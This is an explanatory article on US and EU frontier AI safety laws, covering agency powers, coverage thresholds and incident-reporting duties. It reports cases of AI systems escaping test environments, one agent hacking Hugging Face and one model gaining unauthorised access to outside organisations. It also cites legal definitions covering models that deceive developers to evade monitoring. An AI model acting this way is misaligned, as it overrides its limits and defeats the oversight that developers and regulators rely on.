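# Government Power in AI Safety Laws: Agencies, Reporting Duties and Limits on Regulators

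## What frontier AI laws do and why critics fear them

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models and give government officials the power to enforce those duties. California enacted the first one in the United States in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since followed. The European Union covers the same models in its much broader AI Act, and members of the US Congress put forward half a dozen federal proposals in 2026. Much of the argument over these laws is about what officials may demand or forbid, and what would keep them from going too far.

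A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Because "most capable" is hard to apply as a legal test, lawmakers usually go by the computing power used in training. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and every adjustment takes arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run (Singer and Phillips-Robins 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). Under the law, a company that has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer.

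Frontier AI laws address rare but very large harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model materially contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of these ways: the model helps someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives examples, including a model that generates new biological weapon designs and one that orchestrates an attack on a power grid.

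The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, uses nearly the same figures and the same routes to harm. It excludes harm from information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere. Its definition also leaves out everyday complaints about AI, such as that chatbots are bad for children. The bill would leave state laws protecting minors in place.

Nearly all of these measures use two more terms. A frontier AI framework is a developer's set of written procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. A critical safety incident is an event that the developer must report to the government, such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model.

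### How a statute hands power to an agency

Legislatures rarely write technical rules themselves. They set a goal, define some terms and name an agency to do the rest. For example, the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, does all three.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days from enactment to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks. Under ordinary federal rulemaking procedure, the agency would publish a proposal, take public comments and then issue a final rule, which would bind companies much as the statute does. The Under Secretary would review the regulations every year and update them as the official "determines to be necessary or appropriate".

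That phrase gives the official discretion, meaning room to decide whether, when and how to act. The 180-day deadline gives none, since the official has to issue something by then. The official has some discretion over the content of the rules. The bill lists nine matters that a framework must cover, including cybersecurity for model weights and the decision whether to release a model, but it lets the Under Secretary decide how demanding to be about each.

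Definitions can also create discretion, though this is easier to miss. The bill's benchmark for a developer's safety measures is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as mitigation good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to weigh a model's usefulness to millions of people against a small chance of a mass-casualty attack, so two competent people applying the test could easily reach different judgements. The power to stop a model depends on an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk" without specifying how likely or how soon the catastrophe must be.

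SB 53 gives officials much less discretion. A company chooses its own methods, publishes them and must then follow them, so the state mostly enforces the company's own promises. Earlier drafts would have let the state attorney general change key definitions by regulation. The final version lets the Department of Technology recommend changes and leaves it to the Legislature to adopt them, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum. Officials still have some discretion, since the attorney general decides which violations are worth a lawsuit and the state's emergency office can accept a federal reporting standard in place of California's if it finds the two close enough. Any enforceable statute would probably need to allow the attorney general's kind of discretion.

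### Five kinds of power

The powers in these laws fall into five kinds. Distinguishing them is useful because a person can accept a duty to report accidents and still reject a power to shut a model down.

1. Getting information. Under SB 53, a large developer that loses control of a frontier model, with someone injured as a result, must report it to the California Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days.
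2. Writing rules. The Under Secretary's regulations on frameworks would be a case of this. One rule binds every company it covers, and the agency can tighten it later without going back to Congress.
3. Checking compliance. The FRONTIER Act would make the very largest developers hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body, licensed by the government, that judges whether a developer's risk controls are adequate. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that the IVO would have access to unredacted company records at any time. Private staff would do the inspecting, while officials decided who gets a licence and who loses it.
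4. Stopping a model. Also under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending the development or release of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could reach a model that only the company's own employees use.
5. Punishing. California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report or that makes false statements, and the penalty can reach $1 million per violation.

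SB 53 is strong on the first and last of these but has little in between. Supporters of tougher regulation regard that as a defect. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wanted Congress to go further, complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would have to rest on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The complaint has some merit, because a fine for breaking a promise deters little if nobody outside the company can tell that it broke one. California has begun to fill the gap. Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for IVOs, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

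The FRONTIER Act contains all five powers, so it is the measure to which most of the worries about official discretion apply at once.

### Where the measures stand

SB 53 and the EU AI Act are in force. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 starts at about the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026).

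| Measure | In one line | Status, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | Broad safety bill, including a required shutdown capability | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published frameworks and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published frameworks and faster incident reports | Enacted; effective 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties plus independent audits | Enacted July 2026; effective at the start of 2027 |
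| EU AI Act | General AI law with duties for general-purpose models | In force; Commission powers over these models since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary contact between developers and government before release | Signed 2 June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal regime with all five powers | House bill, sent to committee 23 July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Wide-ranging federal draft with frontier rules | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
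| Lieu "kill switch" bill | Shutdown orders from Homeland Security | House bill, July 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty of care and power to block unsafe models | Draft, September 2026 |
| Cantwell framework | Six principles for governing AI | Policy outline, October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal minimum standards with emergency authority | Outline, November 2026; bill text to come |

Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute. The closest thing to federal policy is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June. The order directs agencies to harden government systems against AI-enabled risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model is voluntary, as OODA Loop's *White House Issues Executive Order Promoting Advanced AI Innovation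 and Security* notes.

The federal proposals differ on who should have the power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would give it to the Secretary of Commerce. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would give it to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The federal proposals differ just as much on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, whose preemption clause covers state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the intended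 targets. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would instead let states adopt stronger protections. A federal law could therefore give federal officials more power while reducing that of state officials in California and New York.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a bill-tracking record, shows no action on the FRONTIER Act since it went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Any of these bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) notes that Democrats will by then hold the majority in both chambers.

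### The overreach objection and the main reply

Overreach is the use or growth of official power beyond what a law's purpose or text justifies. Critics who raise it make several separate claims, and one can be right even if another is wrong. The first is that officials have too much discretion from the outset. A word like "impending" sets no firm limit for them, and companies cannot know in advance when it applies. The second is that official power grows over time. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed the much narrower SB 53 a year later. In September 2026, after a run of incidents with AI systems, he ordered agencies to draw up new safety plans that revive parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). By November his administration was recommending state-set standards, emergency shutdown authority and a power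 to cap AI systems that design their own successors. Critics also fear political misuse, in which an administration uses a vaguely worded safety power against a company it dislikes or spares one it favours. Officials already have some powers outside the safety laws that could be used this way, including export controls, as an order of June 2026 showed. A nearly opposite worry is regulatory capture, in which the agency comes to serve the largest firms. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, argues that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. Critics worried about misuse will want a weaker regulator, while those worried about capture may want a more independent or harsher one.

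Supporters mainly reply that without these powers, the companies will set the rules. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked for binding government standards, arguing that voluntary transparency extends only as far as the companies allow. Recent events have helped their case. California officials cite dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, used similar incidents to argue that no industry gets to police itself, in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The public seems to agree, at least in general terms. A Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek found that 91 percent of Americans favour safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent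 distrust the people who run AI companies. Those figures are of little help in deciding how much power an agency should have. On that question, supporters answer that a law can grant a power and limit it in the same section. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, for example, would have to state its basis and would expire after a fixed period, and the developer could challenge it before a federal court in Washington.

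## Which developers are covered and who can change the threshold

These powers apply only to companies the law covers. Legislators define coverage by the computing power used to develop a model and, in California and the main federal bill, also by the company's revenue or spending. Anyone who can change these thresholds can subject more companies to all of the law's duties, or release companies from them, without changing the duties themselves.

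Computing power is a convenient test because a company can apply it in advance. Developers have to reserve processors before training a large model, so they should know beforehand that they will cross a threshold, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes of the EU rules. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Revenue and spending tests limit the heaviest duties to companies that can afford auditors and compliance staff.

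### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives sets the same computing threshold as SB 53, 10²⁶ operations. The count includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and must report critical safety incidents.

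Two higher tiers are based on revenue and AI development spending, and a company must meet both thresholds to enter a tier. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. It must also publish a frontier AI framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly compliance audit. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period, and must also hire an IVO. Spending on security and model testing counts towards the spending total, so a company's safety work can help push it into a higher tier.

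Three invented companies show how the tests combine.

| Company | Training operations | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aldergate | 4 × 10²⁶ | $22 billion | $31 billion | Very large |
| Brightwater | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $30 million | $4 billion | Frontier developer only |
| Corran | 6 × 10²⁵ | $90 billion | $12 billion | Not covered |

Aldergate passes every test. Brightwater used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in its main training run and 4 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning, and the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold. It has spent four times the minimum for the "large" tier, but because it sells almost nothing, it stays in the bottom tier and is not required to have a framework. Corran is the richest of the three and would pass both money tests for the top tier, but it has no duties because its biggest model used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

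These results can change quickly, since the bill rechecks the figures on the first day of every month. If Brightwater's sales pick up and its 36-month revenue passes $50 million, it becomes a large developer at the next check and, once the law's first year is over, has 90 days to publish a framework. The bill also adds in the figures of affiliates. If Corran bought Brightwater through a holding company, Brightwater would become very large at once. (Read literally, the definition of an affiliate mentions only control through an intermediary, so a court might have to decide whether a directly owned subsidiary counts.)

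A laboratory funded by investors, like Brightwater, could train one of the most capable models in the world and still avoid the framework duty, though a model's danger has little to do with its sales. The gap is wider in SB 53, whose "large" tier starts at $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, with no spending test. Legislators raised that figure from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A company that earned $100 million a year and spent $1 billion on AI over three years would therefore be large under the federal bill but not in California.

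### Who may move the line

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. Each threshold would have to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude all others. The thresholds would be reviewed at least every two years, with published reasons. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule.

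Because the Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but not lower them, an administration that wanted to regulate small companies would have to go to Congress. That protects against overreach but does little against favouritism. Suppose the Under Secretary raised the spending threshold for the top tier from $10 billion to $35 billion. Aldergate would drop out of that tier and no longer need an IVO, while a rival that had spent $40 billion still would. The Under Secretary would have to justify the new figure under the bill's criteria, but a sympathetic official would have some room in judging "whose activities present catastrophic risk".

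In California, only the Legislature can change the threshold, and it must pass a bill to do so. Legislators took this power away from the attorney general as they narrowed SB 53. The regulator planned in the vetoed SB 1047 would have had a similar power. From January 2027, the Department of Technology will give advice every year and may recommend replacing raw computing power with tests of what models can do, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California's arrangement is the most tightly held and probably the slowest.

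The European Commission, the EU's executive, has much more freedom. The AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", and presumes a model has it if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A company whose model meets the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission. The company can contest the presumption, but it must show from the model's capabilities that there is no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

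The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure, and the Act obliges it to do so when technology has advanced. Under Article 51, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it can also designate a particular model regardless of the figure, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria for designation include the size of the training data, benchmark results, energy use and the number of business users. Because the criteria are so varied, the Commission could probably justify designating most widely used models.

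Executive Order 14409 does not state a numerical threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are "covered frontier models" using a classified benchmark of their hacking ability, according to K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). Developers therefore cannot check the result or know what score would have kept a model off the list. This matters less for now because any steps that follow from the label are voluntary.

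### Coverage as computing gets cheaper

Critics of fixed thresholds make two predictions, which can both be true because different trends drive them. They expect the laws to cover more developers over time, because ordinary companies will one day be able to use 10²⁶ operations. They also expect a fixed threshold to miss small models that turn out to be dangerous.

As hardware gets cheaper, many more companies could become frontier developers. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year, which halves the cost of a given training run roughly every two years. It starts from a rough price of 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, at which a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $1 billion. The same run would cost about $190 million after five years and about $35 million after ten.

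Under the FRONTIER Act, though, most of these companies would stay in the bottom tier. A company that spends $35 million on a training run is far below the threshold of $1 billion in three years. Inflation and growing AI budgets will also push some companies past the dollar thresholds, but the Under Secretary could raise them, and the bill lists inflation as a factor to consider. The prediction that the law will gradually cover more companies therefore looks right for the lightest duties and mostly wrong for the heavy ones.

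Coverage looks better in Europe, where the presumption of systemic risk has no financial test. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the 10²⁵ threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but as of April it had not committed to a change. As more models passed the unchanged threshold, coverage was growing without any official seeking more power.

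Wider coverage is also weaker evidence of overreach than it first appears, because training methods improve. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2031 should be at least as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ today. If today's model is dangerous enough to regulate, the later, cheaper one probably is too, unless defences have improved.

Better training methods also make small models a problem. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson use an estimate that better algorithms make the same computing power go 2.8 times as far each year. At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations now will take about 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A developer could then reproduce a model that the American laws cover today without being subject to them. One of Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 was a similar concern that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, or more so.

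The same authors go further and argue that models built on small budgets will nearly catch up with the best. They rely on a standard formula for a model's loss, its average error in predicting text:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is the computing power used in training, and 1.7 is the error that no amount of computing removes. Multiplying C by ten cuts the rest of the error by about 30 percent. The next tenfold increase cuts what is left by about 30 percent again, a smaller gain for ten times the money. The biggest spender's lead over someone with a fixed budget grows for a few years and then shrinks.

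This stronger claim is shaky. Gundlach and colleagues found the data on models with small training budgets inconclusive, and the gap may be steady or even widening. They also accept that the formula may not hold for reinforcement learning, which can teach a model things that are not in human text. But even without convergence, small models would be a worry if they eventually became good at, say, designing pathogens, however far ahead the leading models were by then.

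Tests that rely on officials' judgment would cover a dangerous small model that falls below a fixed computing threshold. The Commission could designate such a model directly, and the NSA's benchmark measures ability, at least for hacking. But this discretion makes coverage harder to predict, because a company can count its own training operations but can't know how an official will weigh a list of criteria. The FRONTIER Act tells the Under Secretary to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold, but allows only increases. Raising it to prevent creep would leave out more small models. The objection about small models therefore seems more serious than the one about creep, since the bill provides a remedy for creep but none for a threshold that has become too high.

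### Whether the EU law reaches models still in testing

Coverage also starts at different points. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, it starts when training begins, and both cover models that only the developer's own staff use. The EU AI Act is product law, built around "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before either event.

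Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made this an active dispute. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) recounts in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's AI Office judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office asked, among other things, whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

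Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports a disagreement over whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that an agent that escapes during development has been put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compared this to a virus escaping a laboratory.

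The Commission's promise not to enforce the Act during testing is hard to reconcile with its earlier position. In September it had told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that duties to assess and reduce systemic risk run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. If so, the Act applies even without an escape, and the company should have been managing the risk all along.

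A separate exemption, Article 2(6), covers models developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reads it narrowly, and a model that a company means to sell would hardly qualify. Article 2(8) is the more serious obstacle for the Commission. Pistillo's best argument for overcoming it relies on one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles. The recital treats a model as placed on the market when the company that developed it builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. On this reading, a coding agent used by a company's European staff could fall under the Act before any customer sees it.

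That argument works better for internal use than for tests. A model undergoing a hacking test in an American office has not obviously entered service, and Pistillo notes that the meaning of service "in the Union" is unsettled. The text seems to favor the lawyers on the tests themselves. The Commission has a stronger practical argument than the lawyers, since the Act's drafters can hardly have meant the research exemption to protect break-ins at other companies, but it still needs a provision that the escape triggers.

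A broad reading of the Act would extend officials' power to much of what happens inside a laboratory, without a vote or any change to the 10²⁵ figure. The Commission may soon have to decide whether to adopt that reading. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter as saying that formal proceedings could open in December or January, and that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that the Commission itself would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

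## Duties to report to the government

Frontier AI laws require the companies they cover to report to the government when something has gone wrong. Larger developers must also send it regular summaries of the risks of models they use in-house. Requiring these reports is the mildest of the five powers, but officials would struggle to use the other four without them.

### One theft under four laws

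Suppose Aldergate, the largest of the three invented companies above, discovers on a Monday morning that someone has copied the weights of its best model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without Aldergate's safeguards and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Nobody has been hurt so far.

Aldergate would not have to report the theft to California, because under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The same condition applies to loss of control of a model. The other two kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the thief later used the model to disable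 a hospital's computers and a patient died, Aldergate would have 15 days from discovering the incident to notify the Office of Emergency Services. If other people were in imminent danger, it would have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

New York's definition is nearly the same, but the state's ordinary reporting deadline is 72 hours, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes that deadline as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

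The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require Aldergate to report the theft even if nobody was hurt, because it covers any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. The 72 hours start when the company has learned enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Aldergate would therefore have until Thursday morning, and it could not extend the deadline by keeping its internal investigation open.

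The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, so the theft of a model's weights may not qualify if it has hurt nobody. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, and two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted.

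| Law | Is the theft alone reportable? | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty for silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | No | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | No | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Under Secretary of Commerce | $1 million per violation per day |
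| EU AI Act | Yes, for signatories of the code | 5 days under the code | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The source for the New York penalties is eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, only the state attorney general can enforce the RAISE Act, so people harmed in an incident cannot sue under it.

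The penalties differ more than the deadlines. Aldergate's revenue was $22 billion over three years, or roughly $7.3 billion a year. California's maximum fine for one unreported incident equals about 70 minutes of that revenue. If Aldergate failed to report an incident for 90 days past the deadline, the federal bill would allow a fine of up to $90 million, and the EU's limit would be about $220 million. Brightwater, the smaller laboratory, has the same duty to report in California, but SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a company with under $500 million in yearly revenue can break the reporting rule without facing a fine under that law.

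California's trigger also fits poorly with the usual argument for incident reports. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* argued that governments need early warning so they can intervene before an incident becomes a catastrophe. When weights are stolen, the useful time to intervene is before anyone uses them, but SB 53 does not require a report at that stage.

The federal bill may lead to too many reports, because it does not define "loss of control" or require any harm to result from it. If a coding agent ignored an instruction and deleted the wrong folder, the incident might qualify, and a cautious lawyer would probably report it. The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer, so trivial reports would take up the staff's time. Neither SB 53 nor the bill treats a failed attempt at misuse, such as one that a company blocks, as a critical safety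 incident in itself. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), however, does refer to apparent attempts to use AI products to make bioweapons.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

A company may use its newest model for months before selling it, often to write code or run experiments with access to the company's own systems. Outsiders can't see this internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send similar summaries to the Under Secretary.

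Both measures allow a company to report on a different schedule. In California, the company can choose any reasonable schedule and notify the state in writing. Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary would have to approve the schedule. This is a small extra power, but a company could not decide by itself to report once a year.

These summaries are a limited check because the company assesses its own model and then condenses the assessment, and SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to demand the full version. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the 2025 expert study that the law drew on, called for a "trust but verify" approach to support innovation while managing serious risks. The quarterly summaries rely on trusting the company, and verification is weak, as ARI complained.

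Employees can tell the attorney general things that a company need not report. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety incidents if they disclose that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. When deciding which employees to protect, the statute defines a critical safety incident more broadly than it does for company reports, so a theft of model weights counts even if it leads only to property damage. An employee of Aldergate could therefore warn the state about a theft that the company had no duty to report, if the theft posed that kind of danger.

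### Who may read a report and what they may do with it

An incident report can describe a weakness that the company has not yet fixed, so a leak could help competitors and attackers. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and protected employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors cannot obtain them by request. The emergency office must also restrict internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to see them, but the statute has no such rule for incident reports.

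The emergency office or the attorney general may send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety, but the decision is theirs. The public gets only a yearly report with anonymised totals, the first of which is due from January 2027. That report should show how many incidents the emergency office has reviewed. Until then, there is no official count to help judge whether the duty is producing too many reports or almost none.

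Companies have more reason to worry about confidentiality under the federal bill. It would limit access within the Commerce Department to people who need the information, but its express exemption from the federal Freedom of Information Act covers only audit material from the very largest developers. To withhold an incident report, the department would have to rely on the Act's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. These would probably protect most of a report, but officials would have to apply them to each request, and requesters could challenge their decisions in court.

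State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the incident reports and quarterly summaries. Many would have a reason to, because opting in would let them sue companies that failed to report. This is a useful safeguard against a federal administration that is lenient with a developer it favours. But it would also put copies of the same sensitive document in dozens of offices, each with its own security and subject to its own state's public-records law. The bill lets the Under Secretary write rules for sending the reports securely but does not specify how attorneys general must protect them afterwards. Adding a sentence that exempts the reports from disclosure in every office that receives them would remove much of the risk.

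Hackers may gain access to sensitive information that companies give the government. In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency disclosed that hackers had broken into its system for chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had taken the data, but it had to warn the companies that the data might have been stolen. A frontier AI incident report would usually reveal less. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. None of these items requires a company to hand over model weights or source code.

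Redaction applies to the documents that companies publish, so it doesn't fully solve the trade-secrets problem. Under SB 53, a company can black out trade secrets and security details in its published framework, but it must explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years. The FRONTIER Act would also require the company to send the unredacted version to the Under Secretary. Federal officials would therefore receive a much fuller record than California's do, which would help them supervise companies but would also do more harm if someone stole it.

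Neither SB 53 nor the bill stops an attorney general from using an incident report as evidence against the company that filed it. A company that expects a lawsuit will tend to read the reporting duty narrowly. California legislators partly separated receiving reports from enforcing the law. A July 2025 draft described by the California Assembly sent reports directly to the attorney general, while the final law sends them to the emergency office. But the attorney general can also pass the reports on to others, so the separation seems fairly limited.

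### The 2023 order under the Defense Production Act

President Joe Biden, rather than Congress, created the first federal duty to report on frontier models. His Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models. The order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which SB 53 later used too, and a lower one for models trained mainly on biological data. Even if nothing had gone wrong, companies had to describe their current and planned training runs, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests.

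The order relied for its legal authority on the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The Act's best-known provisions let the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones and direct scarce materials to defence. Another section lets the president demand information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department had long used that section to send compulsory surveys to manufacturers. In September 2024, it proposed a rule that would have required AI developers to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days.

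Critics objected that the government was not trying to buy or produce anything. They argued that Biden had used a law about wartime supply to supervise a civilian technology that Congress had chosen not to regulate. House Republicans held a hearing in March 2024 titled "White House Overreach on AI", and the party's platform that year promised to repeal the order. Defenders replied that the Act gives the government broad power to collect information, and that the military would increasingly depend on these models and needed to know whether they were secure.

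The defenders had the better argument about a single survey, because the Act gives a president wide discretion to gather information and the order's reporting provision did not require any company to change or withhold a model. The critics' case was stronger against the proposed rule. A permanent duty to report every quarter, including safety-test results, looks more like regulation than an industrial study, and accepting it would have made it easier for a later president to supervise other industries in the same way. No court settled the question. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the department never finalised the rule.

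The order's short life also shows a practical weakness in relying on a stretched emergency statute, since a president's signature was enough to create the reporting duty and enough to end it. The FRONTIER Act would give reporting a firmer legal basis because Congress would have to pass it, though companies could still bring the compelled-speech and search challenges discussed later.

### What reporting costs

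In the 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department estimated that the quarterly reports would take all companies together about 5,000 hours a year, and that no more than 15 companies met the thresholds. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. Even if the estimate was five times too low, each company would need less than one full-time employee, a trivial expense for a developer that spends billions of dollars on computing.

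An incident report under the newer laws should take less time to write because it has to contain so little. Most of the work would be investigating the event, much of which the company would have to do anyway, and deciding whether it has to be reported. A 72-hour deadline is harder to manage because it falls while engineers are still trying to contain the breach. SB 53 and the federal bill both help by letting companies amend a report later.

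Some laws also charge companies for supervision. Large developers in New York must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's cost of handling these filings, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The FRONTIER Act would also charge large developers fees to cover the cost of its register.

The objection about burden is more convincing when it concerns duplication. If the theft at Aldergate led to a death, the company might have to report to California, New York and the EU under different deadlines. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes an incident-reporting duty in Illinois as well. The FRONTIER Act would displace the state duties, so the company would file only one report in the United States. A gentler solution is California's option to accept a federal standard, even one that requires no report to the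 state.

### Late disclosures in 2026

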